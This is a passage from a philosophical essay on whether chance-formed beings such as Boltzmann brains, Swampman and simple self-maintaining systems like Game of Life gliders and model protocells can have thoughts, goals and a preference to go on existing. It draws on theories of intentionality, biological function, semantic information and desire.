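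### From the same brain to the same thoughts

Suppose that you are looking at a tomato, and that a Boltzmann brain matching yours forms in the far future. Pittard, in *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge*, describes such duplicates as matching the whole sequence of states that your brain has gone through in the last several seconds. Horgan and Tienson's argument about duplicates, applied to this pair, goes as follows:

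1. Your brain and the Boltzmann brain go through the same internal physical states.
2. Brains that do this have the same experiences, so if you seem to see a round red thing ahead, the Boltzmann brain does too.
3. Such an experience presents a scene, and it is accurate only if there is a round red thing ahead.
4. So you are both in a state that is about a round red thing ahead, although only yours is accurate.
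5. Accepting what you seem to see also has a feel, and so do wondering and hoping. So the Boltzmann brain shares many of your beliefs and wishes as well.

Horgan and Tienson support the third step with the example of a picture that looks crooked. You could check it with a spirit level. A deceived duplicate of you could have the experience of doing the same, and any apparent readings that would persuade you the picture was straight would persuade the duplicate too. So the same conditions seem to count for and against both experiences.

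Opponents reject different steps of this argument. Dretske and Michael Tye have defended theories on which experience depends on what a brain state tracks in the world, so they can deny that brains in the same internal states must have the same experiences. Papineau holds that experience is intrinsic to the person who has it. But he denies that an experience has truth conditions simply because of its conscious features, as Mendelovici explains in *Truth and Content in Sensory Experience* (2023). He therefore rejects the third step and can accept that a Boltzmann brain might have a rich inner life that is not about anything. Peter Carruthers and Bénédicte Veillet object to the fifth step because they deny that thoughts have a feel of their own beyond the images and words that go with them.

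For the second step, Horgan and Tienson argue that a tomato affects your experience only through your eyes, and your eyes affect your experience only through the signals they send to your brain. If something else sent the same signals, you would notice no difference. This is persuasive but not quite conclusive, because a burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, even though the sun affects your skin only through radiation. The argument also needs to assume that "pain" is like "blister", which applies whatever the cause, and not like "sunburn". Most people would accept this about pain more readily than about belief.

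Loar, in *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content*, sets out the best argument against his own view. A thought can be about something that does not exist, such as the oldest dolphin in Andorra, a country with no coast. But this seems possible only because "dolphin" refers to real dolphins, which requires some causal or social contact with them. A Boltzmann brain has had no contact with anything, so on this argument its thoughts would not be about anything. Loar agrees that reference requires contact, but he holds that a thought can be *directed* at something without referring to anything, even a property. He asks you to imagine being an isolated duplicate of your own brain. You will probably imagine that things seem to be in front of you, not just aches and flutters. He admits that being able to imagine this does not prove it possible.

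Uriah Kriegel reaches a similar conclusion using the example of Bigfoot. People can think about Bigfoot, but nobody can stand in a relation to a creature that does not exist. So thinking about something cannot consist in standing in a relation to it, and Kriegel suggests that it consists in having a certain kind of experience. A Boltzmann brain would also lack a relation to nearly everything it seemed to think about, but on this view it could still think about those things if it had the right kind of experience.

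In *Everettian theory as pure wave mechanics plus a no-collapse probability postulate*, Tappenden (2019) defends a version of Everettian quantum mechanics on which an observer splits when she makes a measurement. He suggests that brains are related to observations somewhat as inscriptions are to sentences. Two printings of a sentence are the same sentence, even if they came from different presses. On this model, a duplicate of your brain that formed by accident would presumably have the same mental content as yours. But Demski's example of the cloud of gas gave reason to doubt that marks formed by accident mean anything. The comparison therefore helps only if brain states, unlike ink, can mean something without a reader. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality think experience makes this possible.

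### What could a Boltzmann brain be thinking about?

Horgan and Tienson allow that duplicates can differ in some of their content. Suppose two men look at different barns, and each says, "That's an old barn." The truth of each remark depends on the age of a different building, so the remarks differ in what philosophers call "wide" content. But they have the same "narrow" content, because each is true only if the speaker is looking at a real barn, not a piece of stage scenery, and the barn is old. A Boltzmann brain that seems to see a barn would share this narrow content.

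The difference matters more for thoughts about particular people. You can think about Bill Clinton because you have heard of him. A deceived duplicate of you would have a thought that felt the same and seemed to be about a man of that name, but it would not be about anyone. The same goes for kinds of animal. The duplicate could think of small furry creatures that meow and drink milk, but it would not be referring to cats. Katalin Farkas and David Pitt think this concedes too much, and that the content inside the head is all we need.

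*Boltzmann Brains and Anthropic Reference Classes (Updated)*, an online essay, denies that a Boltzmann brain could have beliefs about Barack Obama and doubts that it could represent anything. If Obama had lost the 2008 election, the essay's author would have had different beliefs about who was President, whereas a Boltzmann brain would have been in the same state whoever had won. One reader replied that the brain's neurons might still be arranged in what looked *to it* like beliefs about Obama. Both could be right, because the example shows only that the brain's state carries no information about Obama. Horgan and Tienson could accept this, and it leaves open whether the brain is thinking of a president with that name.

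A Boltzmann brain could also wonder whether it is one, as it could on Lewis's theory. "A brain that formed by chance" is a general description, so the brain could understand it without being acquainted with any particular brain.

A chance-formed mind's desires would have the same limits as its beliefs. It could want a glass of cold water, since it could be in a state that only cold water would satisfy. If its brain were a duplicate of Davidson's, it could long for a woman of a certain appearance whom it seemed to remember sharing a life with, but it could not long for Davidson's wife in particular.

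A wish to go on existing depends less on the outside world for its meaning than many other wishes do. Loar suggests that "this sensation" and "this thought" can refer without any help from outside the mind. If he is right, a Boltzmann brain that wants *this* experience to continue has a wish about something real, whereas its wish to see its children is about people who don't exist. Continuing is one of the few things it could want for something that exists, though the experience is unlikely to continue.

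However, the Boltzmann brain would not necessarily have a conscious wish to stay alive. Few people looking at a tomato are consciously wishing to stay alive. They want to in the way that you believed five minutes ago that monkeys like bananas, although you were not thinking about monkeys. Such standing states do not seem to feel like anything, so the view that consciousness gives mental states their aboutness has trouble explaining how they can be about anything. John Searle treats them as dispositions to have conscious states. On his account, the Boltzmann brain might want to live because its wiring would produce a conscious wish to live if it had a frightening thought. Galen Strawson, Pitt and Mendelovici hold that a standing belief or desire is not about anything while it is dormant. They would presumably say that the Boltzmann brain has no state about its own survival unless it is consciously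 thinking about it.

### How long does a wish take?

Horgan and Tienson write that "experience is not of instants". You hear a tune as a tune, and you see an apple move towards your mouth. Even a stationary apple looks as if it is staying where it is. This leaves open whether a brain that lasted only an instant could have an experience in which time seemed to be passing, because an experience *of* two seconds need not itself *last* two seconds, any more than a map of a long road has to be long.

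If experiences take time, as a performance of a tune does, a chance-formed brain may not last long enough to have one. Pittard's duplicates avoid this problem because they match an ordinary brain for several seconds. In that time, a person can notice that she is thirsty or think, "I don't want to die," so a few seconds should be enough for a simple wish.

How long a desire must last depends on what a desire is. If it is a felt episode, it must last as long as the feeling takes. If it is a disposition, it could be much briefer, because a glass that existed for only a thousandth of a second could still be fragile for that long. Deciding takes time, because a person has to go from being undecided to being decided. A Boltzmann brain could begin to exist already intending to fetch a glass of water, and could seem to remember deciding to, without ever having decided.

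The lack of legs does not rule out such an intention, since a man who does not know that he is paralysed can intend to stand up. But an intention usually keeps you trying. If you intend to fetch a glass, you keep looking when the first cupboard is empty. The Boltzmann brain will fall apart before it can persist in this way.

### Could Boltzmann brains be unconscious?

All this assumes that a Boltzmann brain is conscious. In *Lessons from the Void*, Saad explores the possibility that it is not, even if it matches an ordinary brain in every internal detail. Consciousness might require something outside the brain that every Boltzmann brain lacks.

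Saad's main reason is that this would help cosmology. Theories that predict vast numbers of Boltzmann brains seem to undermine themselves, but only if those brains have experiences. If they have none, the fact that you are conscious proves you are not one.

Adopting a theory of consciousness just because it was convenient for physicists would be suspicious, so Saad offers an independent reason. Suppose you seem to see a blue triangle, and so does your Boltzmann duplicate. What connects its brain state with blue triangles rather than red squares? The duplicate is not looking at a blue triangle, and it does not belong to a community whose members go into that state when they see one. The state also doesn't produce behaviour that would suit a blue triangle. There is not even a fact about how the brain would behave if it had a body, because it could be connected to a body in many different ways.

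On one theory, an experience presents a blue triangle only when the underlying brain state would vary with the presence of blue triangles under the right conditions. A Boltzmann brain's states do not vary with anything outside it, so on this theory it experiences nothing and the puzzle goes away.

Horgan and Tienson regard the puzzle as part of the "hard problem" of consciousness, the problem of why a physical state should feel like anything, and they do not solve it. But Saad's alternative also has a gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the worry that merely tracking a thing does not explain how it comes to be present to the mind. The link between brains and experiences is unexplained, but that is little reason to think Boltzmann brains lack it.

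The proposal also becomes more extravagant as Saad develops it. If a whole creature fluctuates into existence with surroundings that extend only two metres in each direction, Saad thinks its brain states will still not track anything in the way his proposal requires. But a creature with larger surroundings could see and respond to real objects, so it might be conscious, and such creatures could still outnumber ordinary observers. Saad considers using evolution to define the right conditions for tracking, so that a conscious creature needs a planet and millions of years of ancestry. Such creatures would know their own surroundings, but their astronomy would still be unreliable.

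Saad therefore describes a theory on which experience depends on the physical state of the entire universe. On this theory, the correct way to assign experiences to physical systems is the one that best combines simplicity with giving observers as much knowledge as possible. This assignment would leave nearly all chance-formed creatures unconscious. But it is then a remarkable coincidence that the laws connecting matter with experience also protect physics from Boltzmann brains. Saad accepts that this needs explaining, but replies that attempts to get rid of Boltzmann brains by changing the physics often need unexplained coincidences too.

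The hardest implication of the evolutionary version to accept is that Swampman would have no experiences either. If he walked out of the swamp with a broken arm, he would scream and ask for a doctor, but he would feel no pain. Few people would trust this conclusion enough to withhold painkillers from him. Saad notes that philosophers usually treat this kind of result as an embarrassment, but he considers it an advantage that the view can imply such creatures are unconscious.

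### Is the feeling of aboutness enough?

Even if chance-formed minds are conscious, an experience may *seem* to be about something without being about it. According to *Consciousness & intentionality (and terminology)*, a brain in a vat can have an experience that feels directed at something, but whether the experience is in fact of something in the world is a separate question. *Horgan and Tienson on Phenomenology and Intentionality*, a philosophy blog post, argues that a state represents a crooked picture only if it plays the role that anything must play to represent one. Horgan and Tienson would have to say what this role is and show that experiences play it.

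Charles Siewert has a good answer to this for perception. If it looks to you as if there is an X-shaped thing in a certain place, you are right if there is one there and wrong if there is not, and nobody has to interpret the experience first. Teleosemanticists wanted a history to explain how error is possible, but here the experience seems to make error possible without one. Woodward adds that the rival theories are no better off, because causal relations alone cannot make one thing be about another. Siewert's answer is less convincing for abstract thoughts. It is clear what would make the experience of seeing a tomato in a certain place accurate, but much less clear that the feel of thinking about democracy settles what would count as a democracy.

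The objection has more force against desires. Imagine a woman who has what feels like a craving for water, but would pour away any water she was given, whatever else she believed, and would never be glad to have it. It is hard to believe she wants water. A feeling of wanting something apparently counts as a desire only if it comes with some tendency to go after the thing, or at least to welcome it.

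Horgan and Tienson can reply that a Boltzmann duplicate of a thirsty person has the tendency as well as the feeling. They think cognitive science should treat the mind as a control system for a possible body in a possible world, whether or not it has either. If someone connected the duplicate to a body like yours, it would reach for the glass. Saad would point out that someone could also connect it to a body in which the same signals made it knock the glass over. But the first connection fits the brain's experience better, because the arm goes where the brain seems to itself to be moving it. We can pick out that connection without knowing anything about the brain's past. So the duplicate could really want the water, although it has no behaviour that could aim at getting it. Swampman has the same thirst and a working body, so he would look for water.

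## Can a self-maintaining system have goals from the start?

Swampman looks for water because he is thirsty, but he would need water even if he felt nothing, because he would die within days without it. Some philosophers and biologists think that goals begin with needs like this. A living thing has to keep doing things to go on existing, so some things are good for it and others bad, whatever its past and whether or not it is conscious. If they are right, an agent that arose by chance could have goals as soon as its existence depended on its own activity.

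The philosopher Hans Jonas contrasted organisms with things that last by inertia. A stone lasts if nothing breaks it up, but an animal has to keep replacing the matter in its body, so it is free of any particular matter but always needs more. Jonas called this "needful freedom". *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran and Egbert, 2013) quotes him as saying of the organism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal".

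The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela gave a more exact account of what organisms do. They called a system autopoietic, or self-producing, if it is a network of processes that makes the components whose interactions keep the network going. Their standard example is a living cell, whose reactions make the molecules that carry out those reactions. Beer's *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* (2020) lists a second requirement: the system must make its own boundary, as a cell makes its membrane.

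This definition doesn't depend on how the system began. A cell made by lightning would be autopoietic once its reactions were running. A thermostat made the same way could keep a room at 20 degrees, but it would not be autopoietic because it doesn't make or repair its own parts.

Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, give a broader definition that is not limited to chemistry. An autonomous system consists of processes that each depend on at least one other process in the system, and that would tend to run down without the others. They argue that if a designer fully specifies a machine and the machine cannot rebuild itself, its goals are really the designer's. A machine formed by chance has no designer, but that alone does not make its goals its own. On their view, it would also have to be able to make and remake itself, and a machine formed by chance can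 lack this ability just as a designed one can.

### What a heart does for the body

Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno used this idea to define what the parts of an organism are for. In their organisational account, as summarised in Dong and Piccinini's *Rethinking Biological Functions*, a part's function is what it contributes to the organisation that in turn maintains the part. A heart pumps blood, which carries oxygen to the whole body, including the heart. The heart's thumping doesn't help maintain the body in this way, so it isn't a function. The account therefore agrees with the selected-effect theory about what hearts are for, but it doesn't refer to their ancestors.

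It also handles the case of the man on the electrified pole. The current keeps him gripping the pole, but the grip has no function because it does not help to maintain him.

The two theories differ on new traits. Dong and Piccinini imagine a mutation that lets a bacterium digest a new kind of sugar. On the organisational account, the trait has a function as soon as it feeds the bacterium, even if selection has not yet favoured it.

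In Swampman's first second, his heart is there because of the lightning, and it has not yet received any oxygen delivered by its own pumping. If a part can have a function only after the organisation has maintained it, his heart has no function at first but would soon gain one. Blood takes about a minute to go around a resting body, and heart muscle starts to die within an hour of losing its blood supply, so within a few hours Swampman's heart would be alive because it had been pumping. This version of the account therefore requires a history, though a very short one, and resembles Wright's idea that a part is there because of what it does.

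The other possibility is that a part has a function if the system is organised in a way that would maintain it, even if it has not yet done so. Dong and Piccinini say that on the organisational account functions depend on present organisation and not on selection history, which fits this reading better. This reading is also easier to believe. If Swampman's heart stopped after ten seconds, he would die just as Davidson would, and it would be strange to deny that his heart had malfunctioned because his blood had not yet completed a circuit.

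Malfunction is harder to explain. If a heart's function is what it contributes, a heart that contributes nothing seems to have no function, and so cannot be failing to perform one. Dong and Piccinini report a proposal by the philosopher Brandon Conley that a part malfunctions if it fails to play the role that similar parts play in similar systems. Lalor's double comes into existence in the middle of a heart attack, so his heart has never worked properly, but the proposal sensibly counts it as malfunctioning because similar human hearts do work. The proposal is less helpful with a chance-formed creature that resembles nothing else. If one of its organs did nothing, we could not call the organ broken, at least until the creature had lived long enough for us to compare the organ with its own past.

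Dong and Piccinini prefer a theory on which functions are regular contributions to an organism's goals, which include development, reproduction and helping others as well as survival. They require the contributions to be regular to exclude flukes. Suppose a headache sends a man out to buy painkillers just before a bomb destroys his office. The headache saves his life, but avoiding bombs is not a function of headaches. Swampman's heart arose by a fluke, but its contribution is regular because it will go on delivering oxygen with every beat.

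### A glider in the Game of Life

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life shows what a very simple self-maintaining thing might be like. The game consists of a grid of cells, each on or off. At every step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. A "glider" is a pattern of five "on" cells that returns to the same shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal.

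Beer (2014), in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, treats the glider as a model of an autopoietic (self-producing) system, an idea he sketched ten years earlier in *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life*. A lone "on" cell turns off at the next step, so none of the glider's five "on" cells could last without the others. Beer also counts the surrounding "off" cells as part of the glider, because the pattern persists only if they are off and they separate it from its surroundings.

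A glider has two basic shapes, which Beer calls the wedge and the rocket. Twenty-four cells immediately surround it, and since each can be on or off, there are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, ways to disturb it. When Beer tried them all on both shapes, 99.57% destroyed the wedge and 99.87% destroyed the rocket. The wedge survived about 72,000 and the rocket about 22,000. Some of these had no effect on the glider, while others changed its shape or direction.

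These percentages make the glider look more fragile than it usually is. Most of the 16.8 million disturbances have about half of the 24 cells on, but only about 3% of cells are on in a typical grid that has settled down. If each cell were on independently at that rate, all 24 would be off about half the time.

Maturana and Varela called the set of interactions that a system can survive its "cognitive domain". In their view, a system can know something about its surroundings only by undergoing a change that does not destroy it. Beer therefore works out what a glider could "know" from the ways it can change. If two disturbances change it in the same way, it cannot tell them apart. Beer acknowledges that this use of "cognitive" is controversial and that "domain of interactions" would be more neutral. The neutral term seems better, because a thing can change in different ways in response to different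 disturbances without knowing anything about them, as wax does when stamped with different seals.

Gliders can easily arise by chance. Beer filled grids of 10,000 cells at random, giving each cell a probability p of being on. A glider has five "on" cells, 17 "off" cells and 16 possible configurations, so the expected number per cell is 16p⁵(1 − p)¹⁷. This is highest when p is 5/22, which gives about 1.2 gliders in the whole grid. The cells around them destroy almost all of these at the first step. But new ones soon form under the rules, and for a wide range of starting densities the number of gliders peaks after about 60 steps. It then falls slowly over several thousand steps, usually to zero.

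In most models of living things, the modeller chooses what counts as death, for instance by deciding that a simulated cell dies when a chemical falls below a set level. *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, 2024) instead derives the limits of a glider's existence from the glider's own organisation. It describes the glider as a network of 352 small processes, such as one that turns a grid cell on, with 5,912 links showing which processes make others possible. The paper uses this network to work out which surroundings the glider can survive.

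They still had to choose what counts as destruction. They counted a glider as destroyed if anything interrupted its organisation, even if an identical glider appeared immediately afterwards. Counting that as survival would change the limits. It is also unclear how to extend the method to continuous cellular automata such as Lenia, whose patterns are smooth and do not divide neatly into separate processes.

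A glider has nothing like an animal's needs. In an empty grid, it will go on forever without finding food or avoiding anything. It does not move out of the way when another pattern is about to hit it, and it could not detect the danger in time, because only 24 cells can affect it at the next step and its survival also depends on cells beyond them. If the glider is autopoietic, then a system can be autopoietic without trying to survive.

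### A cell that swims towards food

Ezequiel Di Paolo had already argued for a further requirement, which he called adaptivity. Self-production either succeeds or fails, so it does not explain how a system could be doing well or badly while it survives. An adaptive system can tell whether a change is moving it towards or away from the limits of what it can survive, and it acts on the difference before it reaches them. A woman who eats when she is hungry does this, since hunger normally comes long before starvation.

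Barandiaran and Egbert thought this left too much unclear, such as how close to the limit a system has to be before it should act. They therefore built a model of a protocell, a very simple imaginary cell, with only two ingredients. F is food, and A stands for all the chemicals that make up the cell's metabolism. Two units of A can turn a unit of F into another unit of A, the reaction can also run backwards, and A gradually breaks down. With their chosen reaction rates, the amount of A changes at the rate

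½FA² − 0.075A³ − A

The three terms represent production, the reverse reaction and breakdown. Suppose F stays at 1.4. If A is 1, the rate is −0.375, so A falls and the cell is dying. If A is 2, the rate is +0.2 and A grows. The threshold is about 1.76, and a cell that starts above it settles at about 7.57. If F is below about 1.1, A breaks down faster than the cell can make it, however much A the cell has.

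Barandiaran and Egbert use these results to distinguish three conditions of a living cell:

- It is *viable* if it will survive as long as the food supply stays the same.
- It is *precarious* if it will die unless the food supply improves.
- It is *terminal* if it will die however much food there is outside, for instance because its membrane cannot let food in fast enough.

In the precarious region, one can calculate the smallest increase in F that would save the cell. The cell's chemistry determines that food is good for it and how urgently it needs some, so nobody has to decide either.

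They then let the protocell swim. Like the bacterium *E. coli*, it keeps going when food seems to be increasing and turns in a random direction when food seems to be decreasing. Its readings are slightly noisy. In one run, a cell that started in the precarious region swam towards the food, turned away, and turned back in time to become viable. It then drifted out of the viable region and returned. Another cell started further out and died, even though it was swimming towards the food by the end.

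Barandiaran and Egbert describe the wrong turns as mistakes. The turns are wrong because of what the cell needs now, whatever its history. A cell that heads for food it cannot reach in time will die, but it is not making a mistake of this kind. Barandiaran and Egbert call its position "futile". A person who fluctuated into existence in empty space and gasped for air would be in the same position.

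Suppose that lightning makes a million of these protocells and gives each a random way of responding to food. All of them need food from the first moment, but some will swim away from it, and those cells are going wrong from the start. Natural selection explains why a bacterium usually swims in a way that suits its needs, but it would be a coincidence if a chance-formed cell did the same. So a self-maintaining system can have needs as soon as it exists, but that is no reason to expect it to act on them.

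Barandiaran and Egbert admit that their protocell is "blind" to its needs. It responds to the food outside (F) but not to its own condition (A), so it would swim towards food in the same way whether it was well fed or starving. This works only because more food is always better for it. They suggest making its swimming depend on A as well, and point out that the movements of many bacteria depend on their metabolism. Even then, they would not claim to have modelled a complete agent, partly because a single reaction is probably not enough to make the protocell a distinct individual.

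### Information that keeps a system alive

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) propose a way to measure how much a system's survival depends on its information about its surroundings. Unlike teleosemantics, their theory is meant to apply to any physical system, whatever its origin.

Suppose there is food on the left or the right, with equal probability, and a creature has time to go only one way. An internal switch, set to "left" or "right", determines which way it goes, and at the start the switch always matches the position of the food. The test works as follows:

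1. Measure how much information the switch carries about the food. This is the sum, over every combination of switch x and food position y, of p(x, y) log₂[p(x, y) / p(x)p(y)]. The two matching combinations each have a probability of ½, whereas they would have a probability of ¼ if the switch and the food were independent. So the information is 2 × ½ × log₂ 2, or 1 bit.
2. Scramble the connection by giving each creature a switch setting at random. All four combinations now have a probability of ¼, and the information is zero.
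3. Let the creatures go, and compare how well they survive. With the original settings, they all eat. With the scrambled settings, only half of them do.

The bit matters because scrambling it makes the creatures less likely to survive. If a creature also carried 1,000 bits about the clouds, and the clouds had no effect on whether it ate, scrambling those bits would do it no harm, so only 1 of its 1,001 bits would be what Kolchinsky and Wolpert call "semantic information". In general, they look for the scrambling that removes as much information as possible without changing the system's viability, and count what is left as meaningful.

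They usually measure viability by negative entropy, since a dead body can be in far more states than a living one. Suppose a fed creature ends up in a single state, while an unfed one decays into one of 1,024 equally likely states. With the original switches, the outcome is certain, so the entropy is zero. After scrambling, it takes 1 bit to specify whether the creature was fed and, in the half of cases where it wasn't, 10 more to specify its state, for an average of 6 bits. Losing the single bit of information about the food therefore lowers viability by 6 bits.

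In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's simulation, the food could be in any of five places in a row. The agent started in the middle with about 2.32 bits of information, enough to specify where the food was. But it could eat from one place away, so it did not need to distinguish between the three central places, and only about 1.37 of those bits were meaningful.

A creature formed by chance would normally start with no such information. If lightning made a million creatures with switches, half the switches would match the position of the food, and those creatures would eat. But on this measure the switches would still carry zero bits of information, because they would match no more often than coin flips would.

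Swampman's case is less clear. He remembers that Davidson's fridge is in the kitchen, which will help him eat. If we consider everything that lightning might have made out of the tree, hardly any of it would have had the right memories, so there was no correlation between the tree's new arrangement and the house. But if we consider many accidental duplicates, each near the home of the man it resembles, their memories will fit their surroundings very well, and sending each one to another man's home would make it harder for them to find food. Swampman happened only once, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure always depends on which range of cases we choose.

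What a chance-formed double learns after he forms is less of a problem. Kolchinsky and Wolpert distinguish information stored in a system at the start from information it observes later. To measure the second kind, they leave the starting state alone and scramble the influence of the surroundings on the system. Suppose a chance-formed creature has a switch that starts in a random position but changes to match the food's location as soon as the creature sees it. If we scramble what the creature sees, it will find the food only half the time. It therefore acquires a meaningful bit the first time it looks, without any evolution or training. Lalor's claim that a double's thoughts are about a fly once he is watching it is appealing for a similar reason.

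A lone Boltzmann brain would not benefit in this way from looking around, even if it had eyes, because nothing it could learn would help it live longer.

Another weakness of the measure is that the scientist chooses what counts as viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept this, but argue that staying in existence is necessary for nearly any other goal, and that we can define it for anything from a rock to a galaxy. However, low entropy is not quite the same as survival. They point out that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a man who turned into a rhinoceros might not lose any viability. A man frozen solid might not lose any either. They suggest using the probability that the system stays in states where it can maintain itself instead, but nobody knows how to specify those states exactly for a real organism.

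### Flames and hurricanes

A candle flame also maintains itself. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax, and the burning vapour produces more heat. A flame that is too small to melt enough wax will go out unless someone shelters it, so a flame can be precarious in much the same way as the protocell. If needing certain conditions is enough for having a goal, the flame has the goal of burning.

Defenders of the organisational account could reply that the parts of an organism help to maintain each other, whereas the flame burns away the wick that helps to maintain it. This reply is not conclusive, because the hot gas and the pool of melted wax do seem to maintain each other. Adaptivity gives a clearer reason to exclude the flame. When there is less oxygen, the flame shrinks only because it cannot burn as much, and nothing in it registers the shortage and does something about it.

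Kolchinsky and Wolpert distinguish agents from "passive" self-maintaining structures in a similar way. Their passive examples include Bénard cells, the rolling currents that appear in a liquid heated from below. They also discuss hurricanes, which get their energy from the flow of heat between a warm ocean and cold air, and weaken without it. If we swapped hurricanes between different parts of the summer Caribbean, an hour later they would be doing about as well as if we had left them in place, so they have very little meaningful information about their surroundings. But if we swapped birds that had hidden food for the winter, many would starve.

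This comparison depends on where we imagine putting the hurricanes. If we included the Sahara, a hurricane moved there would soon fall apart, and the fact that hurricanes normally form over warm water would look like information that keeps them going. The real difference is that the bird changes its behavior depending on where its food is. It flies to whichever tree it hid its seeds in, whereas a hurricane does nothing to find warm water.

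Responding to a shortage is not enough either. Many gas boilers detect when their flame has gone out and relight it, but they do not make their own parts. The candle flame maintains itself without detecting anything, while a bacterium maintains itself and responds to shortages. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that only about one in 2 to the power of 46 million arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* would be a living *E. coli*, which is 46 million bits of luck, compared with about 25 for a BFF replicator. Much simpler systems might also maintain and regulate themselves, but most self-maintaining things that arise by chance will probably be more like flames than bacteria.

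### Needing and wanting

An adaptive system that has survival as a goal in some sense may still not want to survive. Barandiaran and Egbert point out that the norms in their model do not cause anything. Saying that a cell should get more food describes what would happen to it with and without the food. A desire, by contrast, helps to explain what someone does. A man's desire for a sandwich can help explain why he goes to the kitchen, but his body's need for food could be just as great if he stayed in bed.

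Need and desire can also conflict. A man on hunger strike still needs food, and his stomach still has the function of digesting it, but he does not want to eat. If being alive involved wanting to live, nobody could want to die without also wanting to live. Di Paolo and Iizuka allow for something like this when they say that metabolism makes an organism's other values possible but does not fully determine them.

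The improved protocell comes closer to wanting something. If a low level of A made it search for food and a high level made it stop, it would have an internal state that reflected its need and caused it to act, roughly as hunger does in an animal. But this would not be enough for a preference for going on existing. The state would be as simple as a thermostat's, and there would be little reason to say that it was about the cell's survival and not just its level of A.

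Nahas and Sachs (2023), in *What's at stake in the debate over naturalizing teleology?*, distinguish two questions that people often confuse. One is whether biologists can describe and explain organisms better by treating them as having purposes of their own. The other is what such purposes would imply about nature and ourselves. They argue that we should judge the answers by different standards. The organisational account may help a biologist explain what a heart is for, in a new mutant or even in Swampman, without explaining what it is to want to live.

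Its answer about Swampman's needs is still much easier to accept than the claim that he has none until he acquires a history. A passer-by who found him unconscious in the swamp would know that he needed warmth and air, even if she followed Millikan in thinking that he had never wanted anything.

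## When does a tendency to persist become a preference for going on existing?

Nearly everything that exists tends to go on existing for a while, but very little of it wants to. Four examples show what something needs, besides this tendency, to want to go on existing.

A block of granite persists because it takes a lot of force to break it. It does nothing to stay in one piece.

Ripples in dry sand tend to recover from damage. If you walk across them, the wind will usually form new ripples over your footprints. But the ripples do not respond to threats, so nothing changes until you step on them.

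A rat runs from a cat before the cat touches it, because a state in the rat registers the danger and makes it run. The rat can do this without any idea of death. If its nest slowly fills with carbon monoxide, which has no smell, the rat has no reason to leave.

A woman whose carbon monoxide alarm goes off leaves her house even if she feels well. She thinks she would die if she stayed, and she would rather have a future than not. The rat may lack any thought about its own future.

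This ranking can be strong or weak. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), decision theorists can work out how strong someone's preferences are from how she ranks her options. Suppose the woman is going blind, and an operation would save her sight but might kill her. If she would accept up to a 10% risk of death, then on a scale where death is 0 and life with sight is 1, she values life without sight at 0.9. We could not do this calculation for a rat that has no attitude to death.

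### What it takes to want something

The most popular theories of desire explain it in terms of what a creature is disposed to do. On the simplest theory, a creature wants whatever it is disposed to bring about. The rat then wants to live, because running from cats keeps it alive. But running also tires the rat, so it would want to be tired too. The encyclopedia's example is a woman who tends to stutter and so, on this theory, wants to stutter.

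Robert Stalnaker avoided this result in *Inquiry* (1984) by bringing in beliefs. He proposed that to want something is to be disposed to do what would bring it about if your beliefs were true. The woman with the alarm counts as wanting to stay alive, because she leaves when she believes the gas is inside, and would close the windows and stay if she believed it was outside. The rat counts as wanting to get away from the cat, since it will run to whichever hole it takes to be safe. But it has no beliefs about what would kill it, so it doesn't count as wanting to stay alive.

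For a rat, getting away from the cat and staying alive normally go together, but they are different things. When the nest fills with gas, the rat does nothing, even though its life is in danger.

Dennis Stampe objected that a belief can make someone act without any desire for the result. A nervous tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make her double-fault may find herself serving that way. Similarly, a climber might think that freezing on a ledge would kill him, and the thought might frighten him so much that he freezes. Millikan and Papineau can say that he does not want to die, because it is not the function of his belief to get him killed. They could not say this about a climber made by lightning who froze for the same reason, because on their view none of his states has a function. But a simpler answer covers both climbers. If either wanted to die, he would be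 disposed to do *anything* he thought would kill him, such as letting go, and he is not.

Theories based on action have more trouble with a prisoner who is waiting to hear whether a court has lifted his death sentence. Nothing he does can affect the decision, but he surely wants to live. Timothy Schroeder raised this problem with the example of wanting a committee to decide in your favour regardless of what you do. One reply is that these are only wishes. A better reply is that the prisoner is still disposed to act, because he would act if he thought it would help.

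Galen Strawson thinks feelings matter more than actions. On a theory like his, you want to live if you tend to be pleased when it seems that you will and distressed when it seems that you won't. A creature that could feel but had never been able to move could meet this condition.

Schroeder's own theory of desire requires neither action nor feeling. He identifies desire with a kind of learning in which the brain treats some outcomes as rewards and strengthens whatever led to them. To want something, in his view, is to use representations of it to drive this learning. His critics doubt that a creature could want sunny days without ever being glad of one or doing anything to bring one about.

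No animal can learn from its own death, and this matters when we apply Schroeder's theory to survival. A rat can learn from pain, hunger or a narrow escape without representing its own survival. A patient who hears that her tumour is benign does represent her survival. If the news acts as a reward and makes her more likely to go to her next check-up, she wants, in Schroeder's sense, to live.

So under the last three theories, running from a cat is not enough to show that a creature wants to survive. The creature must also represent its own survival. The theories differ over whether it must then be disposed to act on that representation, have feelings about it or learn from it.

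### Does whatever persists seek to persist?

Karl Friston, a British neuroscientist, has proposed a principle that seems to apply equally to all four examples. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, put it informally as "anything that exists is actively seeking evidence for its existence". If that were literally true, the granite would be seeking evidence for its existence too.

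The argument starts with a system that moves according to fixed laws but is also subject to random disturbances. Suppose the probability p(x) of finding it in any state x no longer changes. The "surprisal" of a state is −ln p(x), which is high for states the system is rarely in. Under certain assumptions, the system's motion, apart from the random disturbances, has two parts. One moves it towards states of lower surprisal, and the other moves it among states of equal surprisal.

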